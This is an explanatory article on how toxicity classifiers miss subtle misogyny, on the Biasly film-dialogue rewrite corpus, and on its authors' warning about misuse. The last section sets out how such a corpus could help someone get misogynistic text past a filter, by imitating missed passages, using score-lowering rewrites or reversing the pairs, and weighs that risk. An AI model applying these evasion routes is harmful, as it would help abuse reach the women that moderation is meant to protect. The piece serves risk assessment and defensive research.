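# Subtle Misogyny, Toxicity Classifiers and the Misuse Risk of Released Abuse-Detection Datasets

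## Toxicity classifiers, subtle misogyny and paired rewrites

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive a text is likely to seem. Websites use these models to decide which comments to hide and which to send to a human moderator. Researchers who want a classifier to recognise misogyny have to collect examples of it, and some publish each example next to a lightly reworded version. The Biasly paper, which describes one such dataset, warns that data made to catch subtle misogyny could also help someone disguise it.

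Subtle misogyny is prejudice against women that a writer conveys by implication, without slurs or open hostility. A mild example is "You explained that well, for a woman." Every word is polite, but the speaker assumes that women usually explain things badly.

### From labelled examples to a decision

To build a classifier, developers gather texts and ask people to label each one as abusive or harmless. The model converts each text into numbers and uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares that score with the human label and adjusts the model's weights so that the next score for a similar text is closer to the label. After many such adjustments, the developers freeze the weights, and the model can score unlabelled texts.

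The arithmetic is easiest to see in logistic regression, one of two model types that Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained to detect sexism in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. In its simplest form, the model stores one weight per word. It adds the weights of the words in a text to a constant, then converts the total, z, to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). An invented model might have a constant of −3, a weight of 4.5 for "idiot", 0.8 for "woman" and zero for every other word. It would score "You idiot" at 0.82 (z = 1.5) and "You explained that well, for a woman" at 0.10 (z = −2.2). Because the model weights each word separately, it cannot represent how "for a" changes the compliment.

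The other model type was BERT, a neural network from Google that represents each word based on the words around it. It could in principle learn the phrase's effect if its training texts contained enough examples.

Services act on a toxicity score by setting a threshold above which they flag, hide or review a text. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for commenting software, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to edit it. The software posts the edited comment if it scores below 0.8 and otherwise holds it for a moderator. A comment that scores 0.79 is therefore posted without that review, regardless of its meaning.

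Coral's scores come from Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's free scoring service. The service will run until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Much of the research on toxicity relies on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and caution against reading much into its scores. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one at 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real comment section has. Researchers chose their own thresholds for each study, often without reporting them.

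An invented example shows what the choice involves. A site receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 30 (false positives) | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier does not flag, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The classifier got 930 of the 1,000 comments right, or 93%, which is much higher than its recall or precision mostly because 900 of the comments were harmless.

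Lowering the threshold would raise recall but lower precision. The site might catch 80 harmful comments instead of 60 but flag 120 harmless ones instead of 30, for a precision of 40%. Precision also depends on how common abuse is. With the original threshold and the same error rates, precision would be about 95% on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, but about 15% on a site where only 10 comments in 1,000 are harmful.

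Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call these failures under-moderation, which leaves people unprotected from abuse, and over-moderation, which silences people who did nothing wrong. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, provides an example of over-moderation. All of its entries were harmless, but at a threshold of 0.5 one hate-speech classifier flagged 8% of them, and another, which the researchers chose for its strength on implicit hate speech, flagged 31%.

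### Why polite wording gets through

A classifier learns whatever separates the abusive training texts from the harmless ones, and individual words account for much of the difference. If "idiot" appears mostly in texts that people labelled abusive, giving it a high weight reduces errors in training. The same is true of words that are not abusive but often appear near abuse, such as the names of groups that are often targeted.

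Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* on BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, after training both on about 269,000 online comments. A language model proposed surface patterns that might correlate with a toxic label, and statistical tests cut the list to ten. Another language model then edited comments to remove the patterns while keeping the meaning, and the toxicity estimate fell for all ten patterns in both models. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, and the rest included derogatory language and the frequency of "you". The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the size of each pattern's own effect is uncertain. When the edits targeted one pattern at a time, one of the ten effects no longer held for BERT.

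None of the six identity patterns recovered the dataset's categories for men and women, so *UNMASK* is evidence about how classifiers behave in general. Sen and colleagues tested gendered words more directly. They used sexist and non-sexist posts, all containing gendered words, from a different dataset than the one used to train their models. A BERT model with ordinary training data wrongly flagged 16% of the non-sexist posts and missed 64% of the sexist ones.

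Researchers divide abuse in the same way. Explicit abuse is unmistakable from its wording. Implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse", because sarcasm, ambiguous terms or a lack of profanity obscure it, according to a definition that *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. Many papers therefore call subtle misogyny "implicit misogyny". Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (*Implicitly Abusive Language*) describe implicit abuse more simply, as abuse not conveyed by abusive words, and argue that the design of existing datasets makes it hard for classifiers to learn.

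Some subtle misogyny sounds kind. Psychologists distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes as a view of women as pure and in need of men's protection. People who hold this view experience it as a positive attitude, although it implies that women are weak and less competent. Text that expresses this view may contain a lot of praise, which is more likely to lower a toxicity score than to raise it.

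Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, treat remarks like these as arguments with a missing step. They borrow the term "warrant" from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for the unstated generalisation that connects a remark to its conclusion. In the running example, the warrant is that women usually explain things badly, and a reader who does not supply it sees only a compliment. Muti and colleagues tested two classifiers with extra training for this kind of task, and recall was 0.34 on a collection of English implicit misogyny and 0.38 on an Italian one.

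A failure on that scale may not be visible in a classifier's overall recall. Suppose half of the 100 harmful comments in the table were openly hostile and the classifier caught 45 of those. It would then have caught only 15 of the 50 subtle ones, a recall of 30%, while its overall recall stayed at 60%.

Newer models do better. Crescenzi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, the text of the same Italian comments, and it recognised 77% or 84% of them, depending on the language of the instructions. Adding the headline of the news story each comment appeared under raised this to between 87% and 89%. Llama recognised 97% of the English collection. But every text in both collections is misogynistic, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%, and the results don't show how many harmless comments Llama would flag. The English collection also contains more slurs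 and explicit jokes than the Italian one, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well Llama detects subtle misogyny.

*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested language models on software developers' comments on GitHub. The models misclassified dismissive and sarcastic remarks about women as neutral. They also sometimes inferred a gendered target in comments that named no target, and wrongly labelled those comments sexist.

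### Toxicity, hate speech and misogyny

A toxicity classifier that gives a misogynistic remark a low score may be working as designed, because toxicity and misogyny are different. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make people leave the conversation. "Shut up, you idiot" fits that definition but has nothing to do with women. Hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Misogyny concerns women in particular and need not be rude. For example, "You explained that well, for a woman" is misogynistic but superficially courteous. It could well drive a woman out of a discussion, so Perspective's definition arguably covers it, but a person labelling comments quickly might easily fail to mark it as toxic.

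Models can have trouble telling a personal insult from hostility towards a group even when the text isn't subtle. Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite for hate-speech detection, and compared versions that differed only in which of seven groups they named. Four current language models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95% on the full suite. But two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

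Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. The model with the larger gap missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for the same sentence about another group cited protected status. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. In *Beyond Binary Moderation*, by contrast, a model's justification for letting remarks through was that they did not target any specific individual.

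### Label-changing and meaning-preserving rewrites

A minimal rewrite changes as few words of a text as possible to achieve a stated aim. A dataset that pairs originals with their rewrites is a parallel corpus. A model can learn different things from these pairs depending on the aim of the rewrite.

A label-changing rewrite removes the misogyny, so the correct label changes, as when "You explained that well, for a woman" becomes "You explained that well." A meaning-preserving rewrite, such as "You explained that nicely, for a woman," changes the wording but keeps the misogyny and therefore the label.

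| Text | Correct label | If the classifier flags it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You explained that well, for a woman." | Misogynistic | Correct | False negative |
| "You explained that well." | Harmless | False positive | Correct |
| "You explained that nicely, for a woman." | Misogynistic | Correct | False negative |

Researchers usually call label-changing rewrites counterfactuals or contrast sets. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) treats these as the same concept with different theoretical roots. They appeal as training data because the original and the rewrite share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a model can tell them apart only by the few words that differ.

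*People Make Better Edits* (2023) includes instructions for removing as much hate speech as possible with as few changes as possible. One example is a tweet that begins "I find it weird when girls have ugly handwriting" and goes on to call good handwriting in boys just as weird. One rewrite swaps "girls" for "people" and drops the part about boys, which is more editing than the task needs, according to the instructions. The preferred version keeps both the girls and the boys and calls beautiful handwriting nice in either. Because the gendered words remain, a model cannot separate this pair just by the presence of "girls".

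Meaning-preserving rewrites also have an ordinary research use, which is to test whether a classifier's answer stays the same when only the wording changes. *UNMASK* used edits of this kind. Wang and Song count 2,046 linked pairs in HateCheck, of which 600 change the label and 1,446 keep it the same.

Evasion occurs when a classifier flags a harmful remark but misses a meaning-preserving rewrite of it. A low score for a rewrite such as "You explained that well" is not evasion, because the misogyny is gone. The two kinds of rewrite can be hard to tell apart in a real corpus. An editor trying to remove the misogyny from a remark may delete the insult but keep the assumption behind it, and the result is still a meaning-preserving rewrite.

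Dual use is the possibility that work made for a beneficial purpose also serves a harmful one. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to deliberate, malicious reuse. This definition covers a person who studies a misogyny corpus to get abuse past a filter, but not a classifier that flags harmless slang by mistake.

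## The Biasly corpus and its authors' warning

Biasly is a collection of 10,000 short passages of film dialogue. Annotators marked which passages were misogynistic and, where they thought it possible, edited the text to remove or reduce the misogyny. *Biasly* (Sheppard, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first parallel corpus, to the researchers' knowledge, for training language models to rewrite subtle misogyny. The researchers did not test the misuse they warn about, but they report many relevant measurements of the passages and rewrites.

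### Making the corpus

Four trainees at the AI4Good Lab, a summer training programme, started the project in 2019. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, later took it over, and about twenty people have worked on it there since 2021, according to Mila. The team wanted a tool that would point out misogynistic wording, explain the problem and suggest an alternative. They told annotators to imagine each passage in a workplace email, because the aim was to "gently nudge users towards better language choices".

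Most misogyny datasets come from Twitter, Reddit or Gab. Sheppard and colleagues worried that the open hostility on those sites would outweigh subtler examples during training. Business emails contained too little misogyny to analyse. Film subtitles contained usable amounts of both overt and subtle misogyny, and they resemble spoken conversation.

The team kept American films from the previous ten years, dropped documentaries and films set in the past, and cut the subtitles into blocks of three sentences. Of the 10,000 blocks in the corpus, 20% contain "she", 20% contain "her", and 10% each contain "herself", "women" and "woman". The other 30% are a random sample. Searching for slurs would have skewed the corpus towards open hostility, though it would probably have found misogyny faster.

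Ten annotators labelled the corpus, and three of them read each passage. All had or were studying for a degree in linguistics or gender studies. They first decided whether the text could come across as misogynistic. If so, they chose from twelve categories, rated the severity and judged whether a rewrite was possible. The most common category was trivialisation, which covers infantilising or paternalistic language. They rated severity on an unnumbered slider that ran from no misogyny to maximum misogyny, and the software stored its position as a value from 0 to 1,000.

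The team wanted annotators to err towards labelling passages misogynistic. Annotators were to assume the speaker was a man when a passage did not identify the speaker, and to imagine the worst case when it was ambiguous. Jokes and reclaimed slurs counted as misogynistic, but descriptions of somebody else's misogyny did not. The corpus labels a passage misogynistic if at least one of its three annotators thought it was, which gives 3,159 misogynistic passages, or 32% of the total.

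The annotators often disagreed. Sheppard and colleagues report agreement of 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, and P_e is the share that would match if everyone answered at random with the same overall proportion of "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 19% of the 30,000 judgements were "yes", so two annotators would agree roughly 70% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.47 therefore means they actually agreed about 84% of the time.

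The same totals allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. Leaving aside the "unclear" answers, only one of the three expert annotators saw misogyny in just under half of the 3,159 passages, and all three saw it in about a quarter. So when a classifier gives one of these passages a low score, there is a good chance that two of the three experts saw no misogyny in it either.

Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) found similar disagreement in *BiaSWE*, which adapted Biasly's guidelines to 450 posts from a Swedish forum. At least one expert found misogyny in 243 posts, but the experts were unanimous about only 139 of these. Kukk and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to missing context, which Biasly's three-sentence film excerpts also lack. They kept the severity ratings but did not ask for rewrites, so the Swedish dataset is not a parallel corpus.

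### The rewrites

Biasly's annotators rewrote passages to remove the misogyny, changing as little as they could. In one passage a speaker says "Girl could you give us a second?", and all three annotators deleted only "Girl". If a passage's main point was to denigrate women, or one woman for being a woman, they marked a rewrite as impossible, because removing the misogyny would also remove the message.

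The rule leaves room for judgement. An annotator who read "You explained that well, for a woman" as a clumsy compliment would delete the last three words, while another who read it as a put-down would decide that it could not be rewritten.

The rule also depends on a passage's purpose, not its severity. Sheppard and colleagues' high-severity example, in which the speaker compares a woman to an object, has a rewrite, but their medium-severity example, which implies that a woman needs a man in her life, does not.

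The annotators wrote 2,977 rewrites of 1,985 passages, since up to three people could rewrite the same one. The other 1,174 misogynistic passages have no rewrite. By design, these include the passages whose whole point is to demean women, which are presumably the ones a malicious user would most want to disguise.

Annotators rated each rewrite on the same severity slider. The original passages averaged 344.8 out of 1,000 and the rewrites 53.6. Most of that drop is probably real, but the two means are not strictly comparable. The first appears to cover all the misogynistic passages, including those that nobody rewrote, and the second comes from annotators rating rewrites they had just written.

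In the guidelines, the team asked annotators to rewrite texts to remove as much misogyny as they could without drastically altering the purpose, and acknowledged that in some examples the misogyny "has not been eliminated, only reduced". One example turns "Women are good at child-rearing" into "Many women are good at child-rearing", which is a weaker form of the same stereotype. Another replaces a slur with "women" but keeps a demeaning claim about what women should do, and the team describes the result as still highly misogynistic.

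Sheppard and colleagues do not count these partial rewrites, but their figures imply a minimum. The rewrite scores have a mean of 53.6 and a standard deviation of 115.8. Because scores cannot fall below zero, the share above zero must be at least the square of the mean divided by the average of the squared scores, which is 53.6² / (53.6² + 115.8²), or 0.176. By the annotators' ratings, at least 17% of the rewrites therefore still contain some misogyny, and the true share could be much higher.

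The team wanted rewrites that would change a text's label, but an unknown number in effect preserve its meaning, and only those could serve as examples of evasion. The dataset stores a severity rating with each rewrite, so researchers can keep only the clean ones.

### Perspective API's scores

Perspective API gave the original passages an average toxicity score of 32.06 out of 100 and the annotators' rewrites 23.82. Both averages are far below 80, the score at which Coral's software warns a commenter by default.

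Sheppard and colleagues compared these averages with two other parallel corpora. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) gives the size of that corpus as 12,610 sentences, drawn from Reddit, Twitter and a Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments. The other corpus, APPDIA, has close to 2,000 offensive Reddit comments with paraphrases by expert sociolinguists.

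| Corpus | Mean score of originals | Mean score of human rewrites | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 74.18 | 14.35 | 59.83 |
| APPDIA | 66.20 | 22.37 | 43.83 |
| Biasly | 32.06 | 23.82 | 8.24 |

Biasly's annotators were solving a different problem from ParaDetox's, so the much smaller drop in its scores does not mean they did a worse job. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which extends the ParaDetox method to more languages, limits toxicity to "vulgar or profane language". Removing a swear word can take a sentence from a high score to a low one. Biasly's originals started with low scores. Its annotators were also to leave name-calling and other kinds of prejudice alone unless they contributed to the misogyny, which may be why Biasly's rewrites score higher on average than ParaDetox's. Part of ParaDetox comes from Jigsaw's own data, so Perspective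 may also be unusually good at scoring its originals.

A mean of 32.06 is consistent with Perspective often overlooking subtle misogyny, but it does not measure recall. Roughly the same mean would arise if every passage scored 32, or if a fifth scored 90 and the rest 17. A site with a threshold of 80 would flag no passages in the first case and a fifth of them in the second. Sheppard and colleagues do not report how many passages exceeded any threshold.

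The toxicity and severity means may also cover different passages. Sheppard and colleagues report the toxicity means alongside test results for their rewriting models. Those tests needed passages that had a rewrite, which would exclude text written purely to denigrate women. A severity of 344.8 out of 1,000 and a toxicity of 32.06 out of 100 therefore don't show that Perspective got the severity about right.

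A more direct comparison supports the opposite conclusion, at least at first sight. Sheppard and colleagues converted severity to a 0-to-1 scale, took only the misogynistic passages, and calculated how well Perspective's scores predicted the annotators' ratings. Their measure was R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean severity)

The denominator is the error from guessing the mean severity every time, whatever the text. R-squared is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for this constant guess. Perspective's was −1.215, so its squared error was 2.215 times that of the constant guess. On the original 1,000-point slider, Perspective's typical (root-mean-square) error was 288 points. The published figures imply about 194 for the constant guess.

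R-squared penalises a predictor for using a different scale, so Perspective's −1.215 does not prove that it cannot tell mild misogyny from severe. Suppose three passages have severities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a classifier scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The classifier has ranked them perfectly, yet its R-squared is −36.5. Jigsaw did not design its toxicity score to match Biasly's slider, and a rank correlation, which Sheppard and colleagues do not report, would have been a fairer test. The result does show that nobody should use a raw Perspective score to measure how misogynistic a passage is.

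Severity was hard to predict even for a model trained on Biasly's ratings. A BERT model reached an R-squared of 0.175, with a typical error of 176 points, not much better than the constant guess. *Subtle Misogyny Detection and Mitigation* (Sheppard, Richter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported R-squared values of 0.324 for BERT and −1.761 for Perspective, but it included the harmless passages with a severity of zero. BERT probably scored higher there because it could tell misogynistic passages from harmless ones, which is easier than telling mild misogyny from severe.

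In the 2024 tests, 13 of the 15 BERT predictions that missed by more than 0.4 were too low. The worst errors included strongly patronising or controlling passages full of positive words. Sheppard and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was partly reacting to the pleasant tone.

### The trained detector

Sheppard and colleagues also trained four models to label passages as misogynistic or not, using 80% of the corpus for training and 10% for the final test. The best was DeBERTa v3, a relative of BERT. Averaged over three training runs, its recall for misogynistic passages was 0.725 and its precision was 0.744. This gives an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), of 0.734. The F1 score for harmless passages was 0.879, and the average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, was 0.807.

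Film dialogue does not seem unusually difficult for a model trained on examples of it. When the team trained and tested DeBERTa in the same way on four other sexism and misogyny datasets, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.707 to 0.877.

The team's linguist then examined the errors from the best single run, which had 85 false negatives and 80 false positives. All three annotators had seen misogyny in only one of the 85 missed passages, and recognising it there took sophisticated reasoning. Two annotators had seen misogyny in 14 of the others, one had seen it in 69, and the last passage had an "unclear" rating. If the test set had the same mix as the whole corpus, the model missed one of around 75 passages that all three annotators had called misogynistic.

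Many of the other 84 misses may be borderline passages, since only one annotator flagged them. In that case, the model did better than its recall suggests. But Sheppard and colleagues chose the one-vote rule because they thought a majority vote would discard the subtlest cases. If they were right, the model missed the kind of passage the corpus was supposed to help with.

The false positives included passages about female animals, passages that used "girl" for an actual child, and passages about violence that was not aimed at women. Overt words also seem to have helped a separate model that the team trained to categorise misogyny. One common slur appeared in 11 of the 102 passages that this model categorised perfectly, but in only 2 of the 213 it got wrong. Biasly therefore contains some overt misogyny alongside the subtle kind, and a model can learn from the slurs in it.

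### The trained rewriters

For the rewriting task, Sheppard and colleagues trained three language models (BART, FLAN-T5 and Alpaca-LoRA) on the pairs. The models' outputs had average Perspective scores between 25.23 and 28.51, compared with 32.06 for the originals and 23.82 for the human rewrites.

The models score very well on the automatic measures, but none of these measures misogyny, so there is no figure for how often a model removed it. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with a human rewrite, all three models scored above 85 out of 100, compared with between 53 and 56 on ParaDetox. But Biasly's annotators changed so few words that a model could score well by copying its input. The other measures compare the output's meaning with the original's or estimate the output's toxicity.

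Sheppard and colleagues therefore compared Alpaca-LoRA's outputs with the annotators' rewrites by hand. The model matched an annotator's rewrite exactly 23% of the time. It was good at frequent, obvious changes, such as replacing "girl" with "woman", and at narrowing generalisations so that they no longer covered all women. It was worse with verbs, and tended to miss the difference in how much say a woman has when a man is "getting her" to do something rather than "asking her" to do it.

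Some outputs were exact copies of the original. Others were less toxic but still misogynistic. In one, the model softened a general insult but kept a term for a woman that the annotator had replaced. Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, but it produced the kind of text that the warning is about, which expresses the same prejudice in milder words.

Sheppard and colleagues say this happened occasionally but do not give a count. They also do not report whether any classifier would have flagged the original and passed the new version. The example is better evidence that a rewrite can lower toxicity without removing misogyny than that rewriting works as a disguise.

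### The warning and the reply to it

In the paper's social impacts statement, Sheppard and colleagues warn of two misuses. Malicious users could use the dataset to create content that evades toxicity classifiers "by rendering the misogynistic text more subtle". Someone could also use "this model" to introduce subtle bias into statements that were not misogynistic before. The paper describes several models, but "this model" presumably refers to a rewriting model trained on the pairs.

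Only the first of these is evasion. In the second, the original is harmless and there is nothing to disguise.

Sheppard and colleagues give no example of either misuse and no estimate of how likely it is. The low Perspective averages fit their assumption that subtle misogyny tends to evade existing classifiers, but nothing in the paper shows whether the corpus would make anyone better at writing it.

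Sheppard and colleagues respond to their own warning by saying that the danger is one of the reasons for doing the work. They argue that existing tools already miss subtle misogyny, and they want to support the development of detectors that catch it along with the overt kind. This is a reasonable argument if the detectors get built and work on what people write online. In the limitations section, however, they say it is unclear how well models trained on film subtitles will do on social media. The paper therefore leaves both the misuse risk and the benefit they set against it untested.

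The rest of the statement is about the annotators, who repeatedly had to read misogynistic text, some of which mentioned violence or suicide. The team offered mental health resources and regular check-ins, and seven of the ten annotators rated their comfort with the task at 4 or 5 out of 5. The statement includes no proposed limits on who can have the data or how they can use it.

### The release

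Sheppard and colleagues had already given the same warning in their November 2023 preprint, well before the release. In the preprint, they also planned to release the dataset as an open-source resource "along with its datasheet and bias statement". A datasheet explains how a dataset was made, what it is for and how people should not use it. In the 2024 paper, they call the dataset open-source but no longer mention either document, referring only to "accompanying documentation" that would help users understand the dataset's limitations.

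The datasheet and bias statement do not seem to have appeared. In January 2026, Mila's *Biasly* page linked to the dataset, both versions of the paper, the Swedish dataset and a University of Toronto case study in which Meager presents the project as a potential model of responsible AI development. It listed neither document. The dataset's download page, Hugging Face's *Biasly*, had neither in April 2025. It explained where the passages came from and what each column contained, but included no licence, list of forbidden uses or mention of the misuse warning.

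The 2024 paper contains much of what a datasheet would, including the full annotation guidelines and demographic details for nine of the ten annotators. The important gap is guidance on use. Someone who downloaded the files without reading the paper would not learn that their creators had foreseen a way to abuse them. Mila has a general policy of assessing potential impacts before deployment, but it states this policy for its tools and promises to open-source its datasets.

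The term "open-source" also needs some qualification. As of April 2025, users had to log in to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, and agree to share their contact information before they could reach Biasly's files. This is a light form of gated access, where users must identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading. The public part of the page listed no other condition.

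Other dataset owners ask for more. To access one unrelated gated dataset on Hugging Face, users must confirm that they will not use it for harmful purposes or share any part of it, and allow three to five business days for the owners to process the request. Biasly's page showed 83 downloads in the previous month but did not indicate why people wanted the data.

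## How a released corpus could help someone evade a classifier

Sheppard and colleagues warn that their data could help people write misogyny that gets past a filter, but they do not explain how a file of film dialogue would help. A malicious user could imitate passages that classifiers already miss, learn from the pairs how to lower a text's score without removing the prejudice, or use the pairs in reverse to make neutral text misogynistic. Each method depends on different facts about the corpus.

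### Imitating passages that classifiers miss

Imitation works only if the corpus contains misogynistic passages that score below the target service's threshold and the user can tell which ones they are. New text modelled on those passages also has to score below the threshold. The user has to learn something from the examples too, and someone who can already write a polite put-down gains little from them.

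Biasly probably meets the first condition easily. The originals average 32 out of 100 on Perspective API, so many of them might pass unchanged on a site that acts only on scores of 80 or above. The rewrites hardly matter here, since any labelled collection of subtle misogyny would carry the same risk without them.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Biasly's severity ratings are not toxicity scores, so the user would need access to the service's classifier, or a similar one, to learn which passages it misses. But a person with that access could test their own sentences without the corpus. Some sites already provide this kind of feedback. Coral's software, for example, warns commenters and lets them edit.

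The wording comes from films, so it was also public before the corpus existed. Biasly adds experts' selection and ratings of the misogynistic passages. Even these are of limited use to a malicious user, since some of the passages may get past a classifier only because most readers would see nothing wrong with them.

### Lowering the score more than the harm

Rewriting is closer to what the warning describes. Let s(x) be a classifier's score for a text x, h(x) the harm in it, and t the threshold. A rewrite x′ is useful for evasion if

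s(x) ≥ t, s(x′) < t, and h(x′) is still close to h(x).

A model trained on pairs will learn this kind of change only if enough of the pairs show it.

On average, Biasly's pairs show the opposite of what an evader needs. Mean severity is 84% lower for the rewrites than for the originals, while the mean Perspective score is only 26% lower. The two comparisons may cover different passages, but the gap is large. A model that learned the average edit perfectly would remove most of the misogyny and lower the score much less. A pair whose original scores 32 also cannot show how to get a passage below a threshold of 80, because the original is already below it.

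The rewriting models that Sheppard and colleagues trained lowered the average score by between 3.6 and 6.8 points. A cut of 6.8 points to every comment would bring only those that had scored below about 87 under a threshold of 80. Real cuts are presumably uneven, and deleting a slur may lower a score much further. But a user would most need to disguise the most openly hostile passages, and the corpus has no rewrites of those whose main point is to denigrate women for a model to learn from.

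The best evidence for this route is the minority of rewrites, at least 17% (more than 500), that reduced the misogyny without removing it. Biasly includes severity ratings for each original and its rewrite, so comparing these with a classifier's scores would show where the scores don't match the harm. Defenders want the same pairs to test whether a classifier responds to prejudice or only to rude words. Nobody knows whether a few hundred pairs would be enough to train a model that disguises new text.

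ParaDetox, an older dataset, is arguably better suited to evasion because its rewrites lower the average Perspective score by 81%. A rewrite that removes only the profanity from a prejudiced sentence leaves the prejudice in place. ParaDetox is not about misogyny, and many of its sentences may contain no prejudice, but people could already download pairs with large drops in score two years before the Biasly paper came out.

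### Reversing the pairs

The second misuse in the warning is to train a model on the pairs in reverse, so that it takes the rewrite as input and produces the original. This works only if the edits follow patterns that carry over to unrelated text and the added bias is mild enough to stay under the classifier's threshold. The output must also be something the user could not easily have written without the model.

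Biasly's edits are small and often regular, so a model should easily learn to apply or reverse them. Many are also simple enough to reverse by hand. Reversing one of the paper's examples only requires adding "Girl" before "could you give us a second?" A model would mainly help someone who wanted to alter thousands of texts automatically. It would mostly learn condescension, because the corpus has no neutral versions of text written purely to demean women.

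The closest experiment concerns overt abuse. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had language models write toxic versions of ParaDetox's neutral sentences to see whether machine-written abuse could replace human-written abuse in training data. The models could write toxic versions, but they kept reusing the same few insults. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and the five machine-written sets contained between 293 and 367. Rewriting models trained on the machine-written sets also did worse at removing toxicity, scoring between 0.428 and 0.459 on a combined measure, compared with 0.481 for human data. Subtle bias has no comparable vocabulary to count, so it is hard to say whether machine-written examples of it would be as repetitive.

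### Added risk and added detection

All three routes are possible in principle, but people could write subtle misogyny before Biasly existed. The relevant risk is the misuse a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this marginal risk. The paper is about AI models that anyone can download, but the reasoning applies equally to a dataset.

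A simple version multiplies the improvement in success by the number of people who would use the corpus for this purpose. The corresponding benefit is the gain in detection multiplied by the share of services that adopt it. To compare the two, both need to be in the same unit, here the number of harmful texts per year:

Extra texts that get through = (success with the corpus − success without it) × people who use it × texts per person

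Extra texts caught = (recall with the corpus − recall without it) × share of services that adopt the detector × harmful texts on all services

The following figures are invented. Suppose people who try to disguise misogyny succeed 60% of the time without the corpus and 65% with it. If 200 people use it and each posts 50 texts a year, 500 more texts get through each year. Suppose also that all services together receive a million subtly misogynistic comments a year, and that training a detector on the corpus raises its recall from 30% to 34%. If services that handle 5% of these comments adopt the new detector, they catch 2,000 more comments a year. The table changes one input at a time.

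| Change to the invented figures | Extra texts that get through | Extra texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 2,000 |
| Adoption is 1% instead of 5% | 500 | 400 |
| 1,000 people use the corpus instead of 200 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Success without the corpus is 64% instead of 60% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Recall does not improve | 500 | 0 |

Because the terms on each side are multiplied, one value near zero brings that side's total close to zero. For example, the corpus adds no risk, however many people download it, if they would succeed just as often without it. Likewise, an accurate detector brings no benefit if no service adopts it. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit and the risk are equal at 1.25% adoption or at 800 malicious users. The benefit has a built-in advantage because a better detector works on everybody's comments, while the misuse involves only people who seek out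 the corpus.

The calculation assumes that every text is equally harmful, although a remark softened to get past a filter may hurt less than the original. It also leaves out the harmless comments that the new detector would wrongly flag and the disguised texts that it would catch. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, so comparing the two totals goes further than they do.

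The inputs that determine the result are unknown for Biasly, and researchers' opinions are a poor substitute. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, people who worked on datasets and evaluation rated their tasks' vulnerability to misuse at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who worked on text generation. These ratings suggest moderate concern, but they don't measure how many people would misuse a particular dataset.

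Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps for assessing misuse: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of marginal risk, considering how easily defences could adapt, and stating the uncertainties. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies they examined. The Biasly statement would probably also count as incomplete, since it offers no evidence of marginal risk.

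An uplift study, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it, would provide such evidence. For Biasly, researchers could compare how often people got misogyny past a classifier with and without the corpus. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake intimate images, partly because the models let non-experts make convincing pictures of specific people. Rewording an insult takes much less skill than making such pictures, so a corpus cannot help as much.

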